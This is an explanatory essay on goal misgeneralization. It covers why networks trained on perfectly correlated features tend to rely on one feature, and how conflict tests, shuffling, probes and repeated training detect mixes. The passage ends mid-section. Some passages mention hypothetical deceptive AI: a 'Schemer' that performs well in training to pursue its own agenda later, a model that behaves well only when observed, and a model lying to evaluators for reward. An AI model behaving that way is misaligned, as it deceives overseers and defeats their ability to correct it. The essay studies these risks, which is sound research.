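# Why a model may learn a perfectly correlated proxy rather than a mix of proxy and intended goal

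## Two goals that training cannot tell apart

The examples used to train a machine-learning system usually fit more than one rule. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to detect or pursue. A proxy is something else the system could detect or pursue that correlates with the intended goal in training. Most proxies correlate with it only loosely, and the examples where the two disagree steer the system towards the intended goal. A perfectly correlated proxy gives the same answer as the intended goal on every training example, so the training signal cannot separate them.

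In experiments, a network often relies on either the proxy or the intended goal and ignores the other, rather than following both about equally. Which one it relies on varies, and it may well be the intended goal. Why this happens is partly a question for the general theory of how neural networks learn and partly one for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers have in mind. Alignment researchers study this under the name "goal misgeneralization". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a model that keeps its abilities in a new situation, including those needed for the intended goal, but behaves as though it were pursuing a different goal.

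### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) explains that each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products in several different ways, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The results become the inputs of the next layer. Her smallest example has ten weights, while the largest networks in regular use when she wrote had hundreds of billions. Every setting of the weights is a different candidate model, so training amounts to a search through candidates.

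The loss guides that search. It is a number that measures "how bad" the actual output is compared with the expected one, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts it. If a picture belongs to class A, a network that gives A a probability of 90 per cent has a lower loss on that picture than one that gives it 60 per cent. The usual method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats this with the next batch of examples, often millions of times. The starting weights are random. Because each step is small, the final weights depend on the starting ones and on which small changes reduced the loss along the way. There may be many other settings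 with an equally low loss that the method never comes near.

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to choose its output. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* gives the example of image classifiers, which learn internal representations of edges, shapes and objects and use them to identify what a picture shows. These representations form in the network's weights during training, without a programmer specifying them. A network may never use a property, even one that is plainly visible in every picture.

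Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. If three data points lie on a straight line, infinitely many curves pass through all three, so a method that returns the straight line has a bias towards straight lines. The term is not a criticism, since a method with no such preference would have no basis for predictions about inputs it had not seen. In neural networks, the preference can come from the way the layers connect, the size of the random starting weights, and the search that adjusts those weights in small steps.

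### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into two classes. In the training set, every class A picture shows a red, round object, and every class B picture shows a blue, square one. Two colours and two shapes make four possible kinds of object, but the training set contains no red square objects and no blue round ones.

| | Round | Square |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | class A | no training pictures |
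| **Blue** | no training pictures | class B |

The empty cells are the conflict cases, inputs for which colour and shape give different answers. If the designers wanted a shape detector, shape is the intended goal and colour is the proxy, and if they wanted a colour detector, the roles swap. The pictures, the labels and everything that happens during training are identical in both cases, so an explanation of why the network learns colour, for example, has to rely on something about colour other than its being the proxy.

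That the training loss is blind to the choice takes one line of algebra. Let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue, let *s* be +1 for round and −1 for square, and let the correct label *y* be +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Now consider a network whose score for a picture is

*f* = α*c* + (1 − α)*s*,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the decision that goes to colour. With α = 1 the network follows colour alone; with α = 0 it follows shape alone; with α = ½ it weighs them evenly. On every training picture *c* and *s* both equal *y*, so *f* = α*y* + (1 − α)*y* = *y*. The share α has dropped out. Any loss that depends only on scores and labels is exactly the same for every value of α, and its slope with respect to α is zero. On a red square, by contrast, *f* = 2α − 1, which is +1 for the colour follower, −1 for the shape follower and 0 for the even mix.

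The result also holds for mixes that are not weighted sums. A rule must answer A or B for each of the four kinds of object in the grid. The training data determine the answer for two kinds and leave it free for the other two, so exactly four rules fit the data.

| Rule | Red round | Blue square | Red square | Blue round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | A | B | A | B |
| Follow shape | A | B | B | A |
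| A if red or round | A | B | A | A |
| A only if red and round | A | B | B | B |

All four rules are perfect in training. If the network can output probabilities instead of firm answers, each empty cell can take any value from 0 to 1, and the four rules are the corners of a square of solutions. An even mix is at the centre, with a probability of one half in both cells. Every point in the square has the same training loss, as long as the outputs on the training pictures stay the same.

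Researchers can create this situation deliberately. *What shapes feature representations* (2020) used image sets in which a single number controls how often two features, such as colour and shape, match. The number ranges from 0.1, where the features are uncorrelated, to 1, where they are perfectly correlated.

The closest forerunner of the example in the alignment literature is a puzzle in Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). The reader sees several red objects of the same shape, all called "thneebs", and must then say which of two new objects is a thneeb. One has the familiar shape and the other has the familiar colour. Cotra expects most people to choose by shape. She reported, based on the research available in 2021, that neural networks usually choose by colour. Her more durable point is that neither answer contains a logical error, because the examples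 fit both. A person and a network that answer differently have different inductive biases, meaning that they start from different assumptions.

### The argument for an even mix

If the training data do not settle the matter, an even split looks like the neutral outcome. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

1. The loss does not distinguish the candidates. "Follow colour", "follow shape" and every mix of the two have the same training loss.
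2. Nothing else in training distinguishes them.
3. Where nothing distinguishes two candidates, each gets half the credit.

If the argument holds, the trained network depends equally on colour and shape. Premise 1 is true of the grid, but it can fail outside such constructed cases, and the argument then does not apply. In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin compared a model that always behaves well with one that behaves well only under observation. He asked why training would not produce the first, which seems simpler, if both would perform equally well. Cotra replied, in part, that they probably would not. Human evaluators make mistakes, so a model that sometimes lies would sometimes earn a higher reward for it. In that case the correlation is imperfect and training favours the wrong model, which is a different problem from the one in the grid.

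The dispute is over premises 2 and 3.

Premise 2 overlooks the difference between a finished model and the process that produces it. Two models can have the same loss at the end of training even though gradient descent reaches one much more readily than the other. A real network has no single parameter α to adjust. It starts with random weights and has to learn to detect redness or roundness from raw pixels. Cotra explains the thneeb result in a similar way. She says that gradient descent finds a colour recognizer more easily than a shape recognizer, though nobody really knows why, and that once the colour recognizer is right about every training picture, there is little pressure to learn shape. When the outputs are already nearly correct, the loss is nearly zero and so is the gradient, including the part that would have strengthened a shape detector. A modest difference in how easily the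 two recognizers are learned could therefore strongly affect which one the model ends up with, even if both would give the same final loss.

A defender of the even mix can answer that this only shows that colour and shape are badly matched, and that premise 2 might hold for two features that a network picks up equally easily. The argument would then depend on premise 3, which has its own problem. It resembles the principle of indifference in probability theory: an observer with no reason to favour one of two outcomes should give each a probability of one half. That principle concerns what the observer should expect, not what any particular network has learned. If half of all training runs produced a model that followed only colour and the other half a model that followed only shape, the observer's forecast would be exactly right, but no run would have produced a hybrid, meaning a model whose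 behaviour depends on both the proxy and the intended goal. Symmetry alone does not determine whether training produces a hybrid. A pencil balanced on its tip has no reason to fall left rather than right, yet it still falls, while a marble in a round bowl has no reason to go either way and settles in the middle.

Shah and colleagues start from two settings of a model's weights that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. They write that the model's inductive biases and random effects, such as the initial weights, determine which setting training produces. An inductive bias towards colour would make premise 2 false. Random effects matter for premise 3 because, when two goals are evenly matched, they can lead training to one goal in one run and the other in the next.

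Experiments provide some evidence against the even mix but don't rule it out. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks trained on a symbol and a background pattern together scored 96 per cent on the pattern alone and 33 per cent on the symbol alone. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports that classifiers usually follow the stronger of two correlated features. However, *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) describes a network that based its decision on the sum of two correlated features, although either alone would have been enough.

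### Why the difference matters for alignment

A hybrid and a pure proxy follower behave the same while the correlation holds and differently once it breaks. Suppose shape was the intended goal, and red squares and blue circles begin to appear. A network that follows colour alone misclassifies all of them, as confidently as it classified the training examples. An even mix of colour and shape gives each class a probability of one half. It is right about half the time if it has to choose, and its uncertain outputs might alert someone that something has changed. A hybrid that follows the rule "A if red or round" is right about blue circles and wrong about red squares. A hybrid is therefore a partial success at best, and its value depends on which mistakes do the most harm.

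The gap can be wider in systems that act. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, it was accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It avoided obstacles skilfully but kept collecting penalties, even though it could see them. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. The agent did worse because it was skilled at following the bot rather than at finding the correct order.

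The same paper describes an agent whose goal fell somewhere between the intended one and the proxy. In a simple grid game, the agent earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned no reward. The researchers trained it on short episodes in which monsters were almost always present, then tested it on long ones in which the monsters were often gone after a while. It kept collecting shields it no longer needed and so collected fewer apples, though it did not always prefer shields. A partly intended goal looks roughly like this in practice, with a worse result than the designers wanted but a better one than the pure proxy would have given. This case differs from the grid of colours and shapes because the agent ate some apples in training and was rewarded for them, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart.

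Cotra applies the thneeb example directly to more capable systems. In her terms, a Saint is a model that has exactly the goals its designers want, and a Schemer is one that performs well in training so that it can pursue its own agenda later. By her account, optimists tend to think that gradient descent finds a Saint easily, as it finds the red-recognizing model, while pessimists tend to think that a Saint is more like the shape-recognizing model and that a Schemer is easier to find. Both camps expect training to produce whichever model is easier to find. The disagreement was still open in June 2026, when Rohin Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He still found the possibility plausible enough to justify a significant effort to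 prevent it.

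## What a hybrid would be, and how to detect one

"A mix of colour and shape" could describe at least five different situations, and each produces different mistakes. Suppose from here on that shape is the intended goal and colour is the proxy. A network that has learned the intended goal then labels a red square B and a blue circle A.

### Five kinds of mix

A single network may add evidence from both features, as in the score *f* = α*c* + (1 − α)*s*. On a red square, the feature with the larger weight determines the classification. The score favors neither class only when α is exactly ½.

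A network may instead follow one of the two logical rules, "A only if red and round" or "A if red or round", and give both kinds of conflict case the same answer. It can be fully confident, but it is always right about one kind and wrong about the other.

A switch uses colour for some pictures and shape for others, depending on something else in the picture, such as a light or dark background. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that behaves like this. During training, a piece of cheese always lay near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes parted, were correct in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 71.4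 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Context therefore explains only part of the switching.

The mix may also exist only across training runs, where by chance half the networks use colour alone and half use shape alone. Each network then classifies a red square clearly, based on a single feature.

Finally, a network may represent both features but use only one. Its inner layers distinguish round objects from square ones, but its output doesn't depend on that distinction, so on conflict cases its output is the same as that of a network that never learned shape. By the earlier definition, neither this network nor any network in the lottery is a hybrid.

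### How a mix can pass for a pure proxy follower

Let colour have a share of 0.6 and shape a share of 0.4:

score = 0.6 × colour + 0.4 × shape,

where each feature is +1 or −1 as before. Training pictures score +1 or −1. A red square scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and a blue circle scores −0.2. The sign is always the one that colour dictates, so a network that picks the higher-scoring answer follows colour on every conflict case. Shape supplies 40 per cent of the weight and never changes an answer.

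The network's confidence may not reveal the mix either. A classifier's score is commonly interpreted as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, measured in nats. A red square's score of 0.2 nats means a probability of A of about 55 per cent, which suggests low confidence. But once a network classifies every training picture correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the usual loss further, so scores tend to grow as training continues. If the red square's score grows 20-fold, to 4 nats, the network's confidence in A rises to about 98 per cent.

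At that scale, the network's confidence on a red square falls between 10 and 90 per cent only if α is between about 0.445 and 0.555. If training produced every value of α from 0 to 1 equally often, roughly 89 per cent of the networks would still appear to rely on only one feature. Some of the apparent all-or-nothing behaviour in experiments could come from this effect alone.

The raw scores hold more information. A network that uses only colour gives a red square the same 20 nats as a red circle, while the 60/40 network gives the square only 4. But a lower score doesn't prove the network is a mix, since a network might also give lower scores to any picture unlike those it trained on.

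### Conflict tests and suppression

In a conflict test, researchers show a trained network conflict cases and record which feature it follows. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses a grid of colours and shapes much like the one above, and measures preference between the features as accuracy on a conflict case minus one half, so zero means no preference. The test uses only one of the two empty cells, so it would not reveal a logical rule. For example, a network that answers A if an object is red or round would seem to follow colour if tested only on red squares, and shape if tested only on blue circles.

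Pooling the results from both cells creates a different ambiguity, because an accuracy of 50 per cent could come from an even weighted sum, either logical rule, an even switch, or a lottery averaged over runs. When Dasgupta and her co-authors made two features interchangeable by design, average accuracy over 20 runs was at chance. That average could mean that each network was at chance, or that some networks followed one feature and others followed the other.

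To test whether a learning method tends to use one feature or several, Dasgupta and colleagues also train it on examples from a third cell of the grid, so that only one feature still predicts the label perfectly. A learner that uses the simplest sufficient rule drops the unreliable feature, while one that relies on overall similarity to its training examples keeps using both. Neural networks fell between the two. But the third cell breaks the perfect correlation between the features, so the result describes the learning method and not a network trained on only the original two cells.

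A conflict test also forces a choice between cues, and the result depends on how the test images present each one. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a re-run of a well-known experiment in which image classifiers classified objects by texture more often than by shape. The more of the textured background the researchers left in the images, the more often the network classified by texture.

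Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, draw a broader distinction between the cue that decides a network's answer when cues conflict and the cues it relies on in ordinary pictures. They suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. A standard image classifier kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut the pictures into small patches and scrambled them, which destroys local shape.

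Suppressing colour can expose a mix that a conflict test misses. In greyscale versions of the training pictures, *c* is 0. The 60/40 network, with its scores multiplied by 20, still gives every round object +8 nats and every square one −8, so it classifies them all correctly. A network that relies purely on colour can only guess on these pictures.

### Shuffling one feature

Another approach leaves each feature in the data but breaks its link with the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah, not the Rohin Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*), call the resulting measure randomized accuracy. Let *S* be the part of the input that carries one feature and *R* the rest. For each example with label *y*, the researchers keep *R* and replace *S* with a value *S′* drawn at random from the whole data set. The *S*-randomized accuracy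 of a classifier *f* is

the probability that *f*(*S′*, *R*) = *y*.

With two equally common classes, a network that relies exclusively on *S* drops to 50 per cent when *S* is random and keeps its full accuracy when *R* is random instead. In the colour-and-shape example, a shuffled feature keeps its old value in half the pictures and turns the other half into conflict cases. The different kinds of mix then give these results:

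| Network | Red square | Blue circle | Accuracy, colour shuffled | Accuracy, shape shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | A | B | 50% | 100% |
| Weighted sum, 60/40 | A | B | 50% | 100% |
| A only if red and round | B | B | 75% | 75% |
| A if red or round | A | A | 75% | 75% |
| Even switch | A or B, by context | A or B, by context | 75% | 75% |
| Lottery, a colour run | A | B | 50% | 100% |
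| Lottery, a shape run | B | A | 100% | 50% |
| Represents both, acts on colour | A | B | 50% | 100% |

The 60/40 network is indistinguishable from the pure colour follower in every column, so telling them apart requires comparing scores as well as accuracies, as Shah, Tamuly and their co-authors do. If a network relies only on colour, shuffling shape must leave the distribution of its scores essentially unchanged. In the 60/40 network, shuffling shape would cut half the scores from 20 nats to 4. The networks Shah, Tamuly and their co-authors tested met this stricter standard for exclusive reliance on the simplest feature.

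Hooker and Mentch (2019) object to shuffling tests in *Please Stop Permuting Features* because shuffling one of two correlated features gives a model inputs unlike any in its training data. If a medical data set records sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one can produce records of pregnant men. In simulations where they knew the true importance of ten features, shuffling tests on neural networks and random forests (another common type of model) ranked two strongly correlated features above others that mattered just as much. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the warning and proposes restricted shuffles that stay closer to the real data.

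Restricting the shuffle doesn't help when the correlation is perfect. All red training pictures show round objects, so a shuffle that respects the link between colour and shape can only swap one red circle's colour for another's. Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing a feature and training a new model. That would show that a network can learn shape when colour is absent, but not whether the original network used it. Their objection is strongest when the question is which features matter on familiar data. Finding out what happens after the correlation breaks requires unfamiliar inputs, and a red square is unfamiliar whichever test produces it.

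### Reading the activations

The tests so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. A linear probe uses its activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a given input. The probe is a small separate classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the object is round, from a weighted sum of these numbers. Training the probe does not alter the network, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from that layer, but not that the network uses it to choose an output. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes.

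Perfect correlation affects the probe too. If a researcher trains it to detect roundness using only the original pictures, it may learn to detect red instead, because the labels "round" and "red" are identical on those pictures. The training set needs examples of all four combinations of color and shape.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a similar problem with a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They trained a probe to predict how much of a task remained, and it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. But when they changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple and kept the images the same, the probe's output hardly changed, which suggests that it relied on the images and not on the instruction. A second probe, trained with such swaps, responded to them but tracked progress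 less accurately.

To test whether the model acted on the signal, they then edited the activations in an early layer so that the probe would read more progress. The change disappeared in later layers, and the robot did not switch to actions from a later stage of the task. The model therefore carried a signal that the probe could read, but editing it in this way did not steer the robot. The model might still use progress in a form that the edit did not reach.

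Edits of this kind can also show that a network does use the intended goal. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues found eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese. When they replaced these with activations from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. The network used the location of the cheese, even though it sometimes went to the corner instead.

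### Repeating the training

Researchers can detect a lottery only by training the network repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples, and examining each result separately. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many network sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing one, so the average score was typical of neither group.

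Two groups in a chart of accuracies are not enough to show that each run ends up, by chance, following only one feature. If α varied smoothly from 0.3 to 0.7 between runs, the answers on conflict cases would still form two clean groups, one for runs with α below ½ and one for runs with α above it. Zhao and colleagues checked for this kind of artefact by replacing all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of error, and the groups remained. However, their groups differ in whether a network acquired a skill, so the check shows that real splits between runs occur but doesn't show that colour and shape produce one.

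Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) address the question more directly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. In training, a network could succeed either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nested properly. On strings where the counts matched but the nesting was wrong, most networks clustered around one rule or the other. They conclude that following a rule is categorical rather than a matter of degree. But the clusters come from output probabilities, which can hide a mixture, as the 98 per cent example shows. The number of layers and a penalty on large weights, as well as chance, influenced which rule a network learned.

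On the conflict test, the answers of a third, smaller cluster of networks depended only on whether the first bracket was an opening one. These networks could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because they were almost always right there and the rule fails on half the negative examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the network suppresses it on familiar inputs. A conflict test can thus reveal a rule that has no visible effect on a network's normal behavior.

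When a model is tested also matters. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models that were equally accurate on familiar sentences throughout training. On sentences where two grammatical rules gave different answers, some runs settled on one rule while others kept oscillating between the two. A single test at the end of an oscillating run would show whichever rule the model happened to favor at that point.

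### What the even-mix argument predicts

If "each gets half the credit" describes a single network, it implies a weighted sum with α close to ½. Such a network would give scores near zero to both red squares and blue circles, and it would still classify the training pictures correctly if either colour or shape were missing. Confident answers that follow colour on both kinds of picture count against this even split, but not against a 60/40 sum, which would still be a hybrid even though the argument doesn't imply it.

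Symmetry between the features is compatible with outcomes other than an even sum. Both logical rules, an even switch and a fair lottery also treat colour and shape alike, and the training loss does not favour an even sum over any of them. The argument does not address whether a network represents a feature it does not use, because credit concerns only a feature's influence on the output. To show that a network relies only on colour, an experiment has to find that changing the shape leaves the network's scores unchanged, not just its answers.

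## What networks do when two features predict equally well

In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple feature and dozens of complicated ones, all perfectly correlated with the label. The networks used only the simple feature, which makes this the clearest case of exclusive reliance. In later experiments on pretrained models, one feature also tends to dominate, but these experiments rarely show that the other feature has no influence at all, and some produced models that used a mix of both.

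### One simple feature against many complicated ones

Each example in the main artificial data set, LMS-5, is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to classify it. The first number is the simple feature. It lies between 0.1 and 1 in positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 in negative ones, so one cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are "slab" features. Along each of them, the examples fall into five separate bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts. The researchers call a feature simpler if it needs fewer cuts. They also rotated the data at random so that a network could not find the simple feature by reading a single input.

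In a second data set, MS-(5,7), the simple feature is itself a slab feature with five bands, and the others have seven. A third data set uses pictures whose top half is a handwritten digit from MNIST and whose bottom half is a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros always appear with cars, and ones with trucks.

Shah and colleagues shuffled either the simple feature or all the complicated ones and measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes. Their measure, AUC, is 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for scores no better than chance.

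| Data set | Simple feature | Complicated features | AUC, simple feature shuffled | AUC, complicated features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | one cut | 49 features with five bands | about 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MS-(5,7) | five bands | 49 features with seven bands | about 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | about 0.5 | 1.0 |

The networks use the five-band feature in the second data set but not in the first, so whether they use a feature depends on how simple it is compared with the alternatives. Shuffling the complicated features also left the scores themselves essentially unchanged, which rules out a hidden 60/40 mix.

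A network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the simple feature even when 249 complicated ones were available. The networks could have learned the complicated features, because they reached 100 per cent accuracy on the same number of examples once the researchers removed the simple one. In the picture data, a standard image classifier trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent. The photographs therefore predict the label slightly less well than the digits, but the difference is far too small to explain why the classifiers ignored them completely.

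The result held for several types of network and several variants of gradient descent. It also held when the researchers made the random starting weights ten times larger or smaller. They proved a version of it for a small network on a simplified data set.

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable than the complicated ones. For 10 per cent of the examples, they drew its value from the gap around zero, where it carries no information about the label. A classifier that uses only this feature can be at most 95 per cent accurate, while each of the 49 seven-band features still predicted the label perfectly. They tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best for each network size. These networks scored between 94 and 95 per cent on new examples, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance.

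The same networks were right on at least 98 per cent of the training examples, so they must have memorized many of the ambiguous cases instead of learning a better feature. Here the preference for simplicity outweighed evidence in the training data, rather than just breaking a tie between equally predictive features.

The experiments show small networks relying exclusively on the simpler feature when trained on artificial data designed to make one feature much simpler than the other.

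### Equally simple features and different starting points

Shah and colleagues also built a data set, MS-5, in which every feature has five bands and none is simpler than the rest. Networks that started from different random weights came to rely on different features. This resembles the lottery described earlier, but it shows only that runs differ. Each network could still have used several features. The researchers deliberately limited the training data, and the networks were right only about 75 per cent of the time. Combining the answers of ten networks raised accuracy by roughly 20 per cent, because each contributed different features.

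There is some evidence that a single network can rely on several equally simple features at once. In another data set, ten simpler features had five bands and ten more complicated ones had seven. The networks were trained adversarially, which means that the training program slightly altered each example to provoke a mistake and the network learned to resist the change. A network that uses several features is harder to fool in this way. The trained networks used several of the five-band features together, but they used none of the seven-band features, and shuffling all of those still had no effect on accuracy.

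A network's starting weights can also affect which features it relies on. The researchers first trained a network on seven-band features alone, then continued training it on data that also contained a linear feature. The finished network relied on both. They repeated the test from starting weights partway between this network and a random one. The network again learned to rely only on the linear feature when its starting weights were closer to the random network, but it kept some reliance on the seven-band features when they were closer to the trained one.

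A network that already uses a feature can therefore keep relying on it in part, even if training from a random start would have led the network to use the other feature. This limits what the LMS-5 result implies for current systems, which developers usually build by adapting a pretrained model.

### Whether the losing feature survives inside the network

In *What shapes feature representations*, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers of the time, on pictures in which two features, either colour and shape or shape and texture, each predicted the label perfectly. They then used linear probes on the upper layers to measure how well the classifiers represented each feature, including the one they relied on less.

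One feature was always much easier to read than the other. In both classifiers, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. In some layers, the less readable feature was even harder to read than in an untrained network, so training had partly erased it. The three features ranked in the same order before training, so an untrained network, which takes almost no effort to examine, gave a good indication of which feature would be easier to read after training.

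This experiment shows that one feature consistently dominates inside the network, but not that the network relies on it alone. Hermann and Lampinen tested reliance directly with simpler inputs, strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single layer can compute. The other 16 contained a hard one, which requires combining digits non-linearly. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. The network preferred the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

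Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful non-linear probes did little better. Individual digits remained readable with about 80 per cent accuracy even when they were irrelevant to the label, so the network still represented the digits but had not combined them into the hard feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses the same approach with slightly simpler shapes and textures, and finds that what a network represents also depends on the order in which it learns features and on their position.

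Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often retain more of the features they don't rely on than this suggests. They trained image classifiers from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half always showed a zero or a one. The bottom half showed a harder pair of digits (seven or nine), a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of top and bottom that the classifier handled worst.

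When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training and the bottom half was the intended feature, worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent, so the networks always followed the top digit in at least one kind of conflict case. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new final layer on pictures with all four combinations. The new layer could classify the bottom half accurately for the harder digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, where the difference in complexity was greatest. When as few as 1 per cent of the training pictures broke the correlation, the new layer could classify all three kinds of bottom half accurately.

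The original classifiers for digits and clothes thus represented both features, but their answers followed only one. Accuracy alone can't show that the bottom half had no effect on their scores, for the reason given in the 60/40 example. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried blacking out the top half, but they note that a black square looks more like a one than a zero, because a one contains fewer white pixels. The classifier may therefore still be responding to the top half when it is blacked out.

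Untrained networks already contain features that a new final layer can read, so reading a feature this way does not prove that training put it there. The researchers compared their networks with an additional baseline and concluded that training had produced a real representation of the losing feature. Together with the 2020 results, this suggests that what happens to the losing feature depends on how much harder it is to extract than the winning one. The network may represent a feature that is only moderately harder to extract without acting on it, and may never compute one that is much harder.

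### Pretrained image classifiers and an almost even mix

Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a different result with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water and labelled by type of bird. They removed every training picture that showed a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background correlated perfectly with the label. The classifier had already learned to recognize many kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

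| Test pictures | Label is the bird | Label is the background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background, worst group | 38.4% | 36.1% |
| Only the labelled feature visible, worst group | 94.0% | 92.7% |

When the label is the bird, a classifier that relied only on the background would score close to 0 per cent on conflict cases. This classifier scored at least 38.4 per cent. It also classified almost every bird correctly when the background was replaced by plain grey.

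The right-hand column comes from a reversed version of the task, in which the background is the intended feature and the bird is the proxy. Without the conflict cases, the two tasks have the same training pictures and labels, so the two columns should describe much the same classifier. If so, the classifier followed the bird in about 38 per cent of the pictures in one conflict group and about 64 per cent in the other (100 minus the 36.1 per cent in which it followed the background). Averaged over the two groups, it followed the bird about half the time.

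The researchers also found that the classifier's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This weighted sum, the first kind of mix in the earlier list, arose when bird and background were perfectly correlated. That is probably because the classifier started with usable detectors for both birds and landscapes, so it didn't have to learn either from scratch. The network that Shah and colleagues had first trained on seven-band features was in a similar position.

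Training a new final layer can change the balance between features that a network already represents. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, where 95 per cent of the pictures follow the correlation, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. The method needs examples in which the correlation breaks, so it adds information that the original training data lacked. It helped less with an ImageNet classifier that followed shape in 21.4 per cent of pictures where shape and texture disagreed. A new final layer trained on pictures without their original texture raised this to 34 per cent, while a whole network trained from scratch on such pictures reached 81.4 per cent. Much of the preference for texture therefore lay in the earlier layers.

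Another experiment with pretrained classifiers seems at first to contradict the Waterbirds result. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) froze an ImageNet classifier and trained a small network on the 2,048 numbers it produced for each picture. They found that the small network's answers depended mainly on a few weighted sums of those numbers, called directions.

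On a two-class set of photographs, a small network relied almost entirely on a single direction. It classified about 93 per cent of the pictures correctly. Accuracy fell only to 90 per cent when the researchers kept the value along that direction and took everything else from another picture, but it fell to chance when they replaced that value and kept the rest. A separate network could still classify the pictures well without that direction, so the small network had left a good deal of useful information unused.

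A network that depends on one direction can still use a hybrid of the two features. The score 0.6*c* + 0.4*s*, for example, depends on a single direction in the space of colour and shape, and that direction combines both. The result describes how few combinations the network uses, without showing how many recognizable features go into each. Morwani and colleagues also found that the networks relied strongly but not exclusively on a few directions, by the stricter test based on scores. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant part of the input changed the scores by 29 per cent on average in the photograph task and by 39 per cent on pictures that joined digits to photographs.

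### A ranking of 37 features in text

In August 2026, a study of language models repeated the comparison for hundreds of pairs of features. It used 37 features of text passages, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, contains computer code, expresses emotion or makes a false claim. For each pair, language models wrote passages with every combination of the two features, and a second model checked them. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 had usable passages for all four combinations.

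The training data came from one diagonal of the grid and the test data from the other. For example, the researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language. They also trained on the opposite diagonal for every pair, for a total of 1,326 contests.

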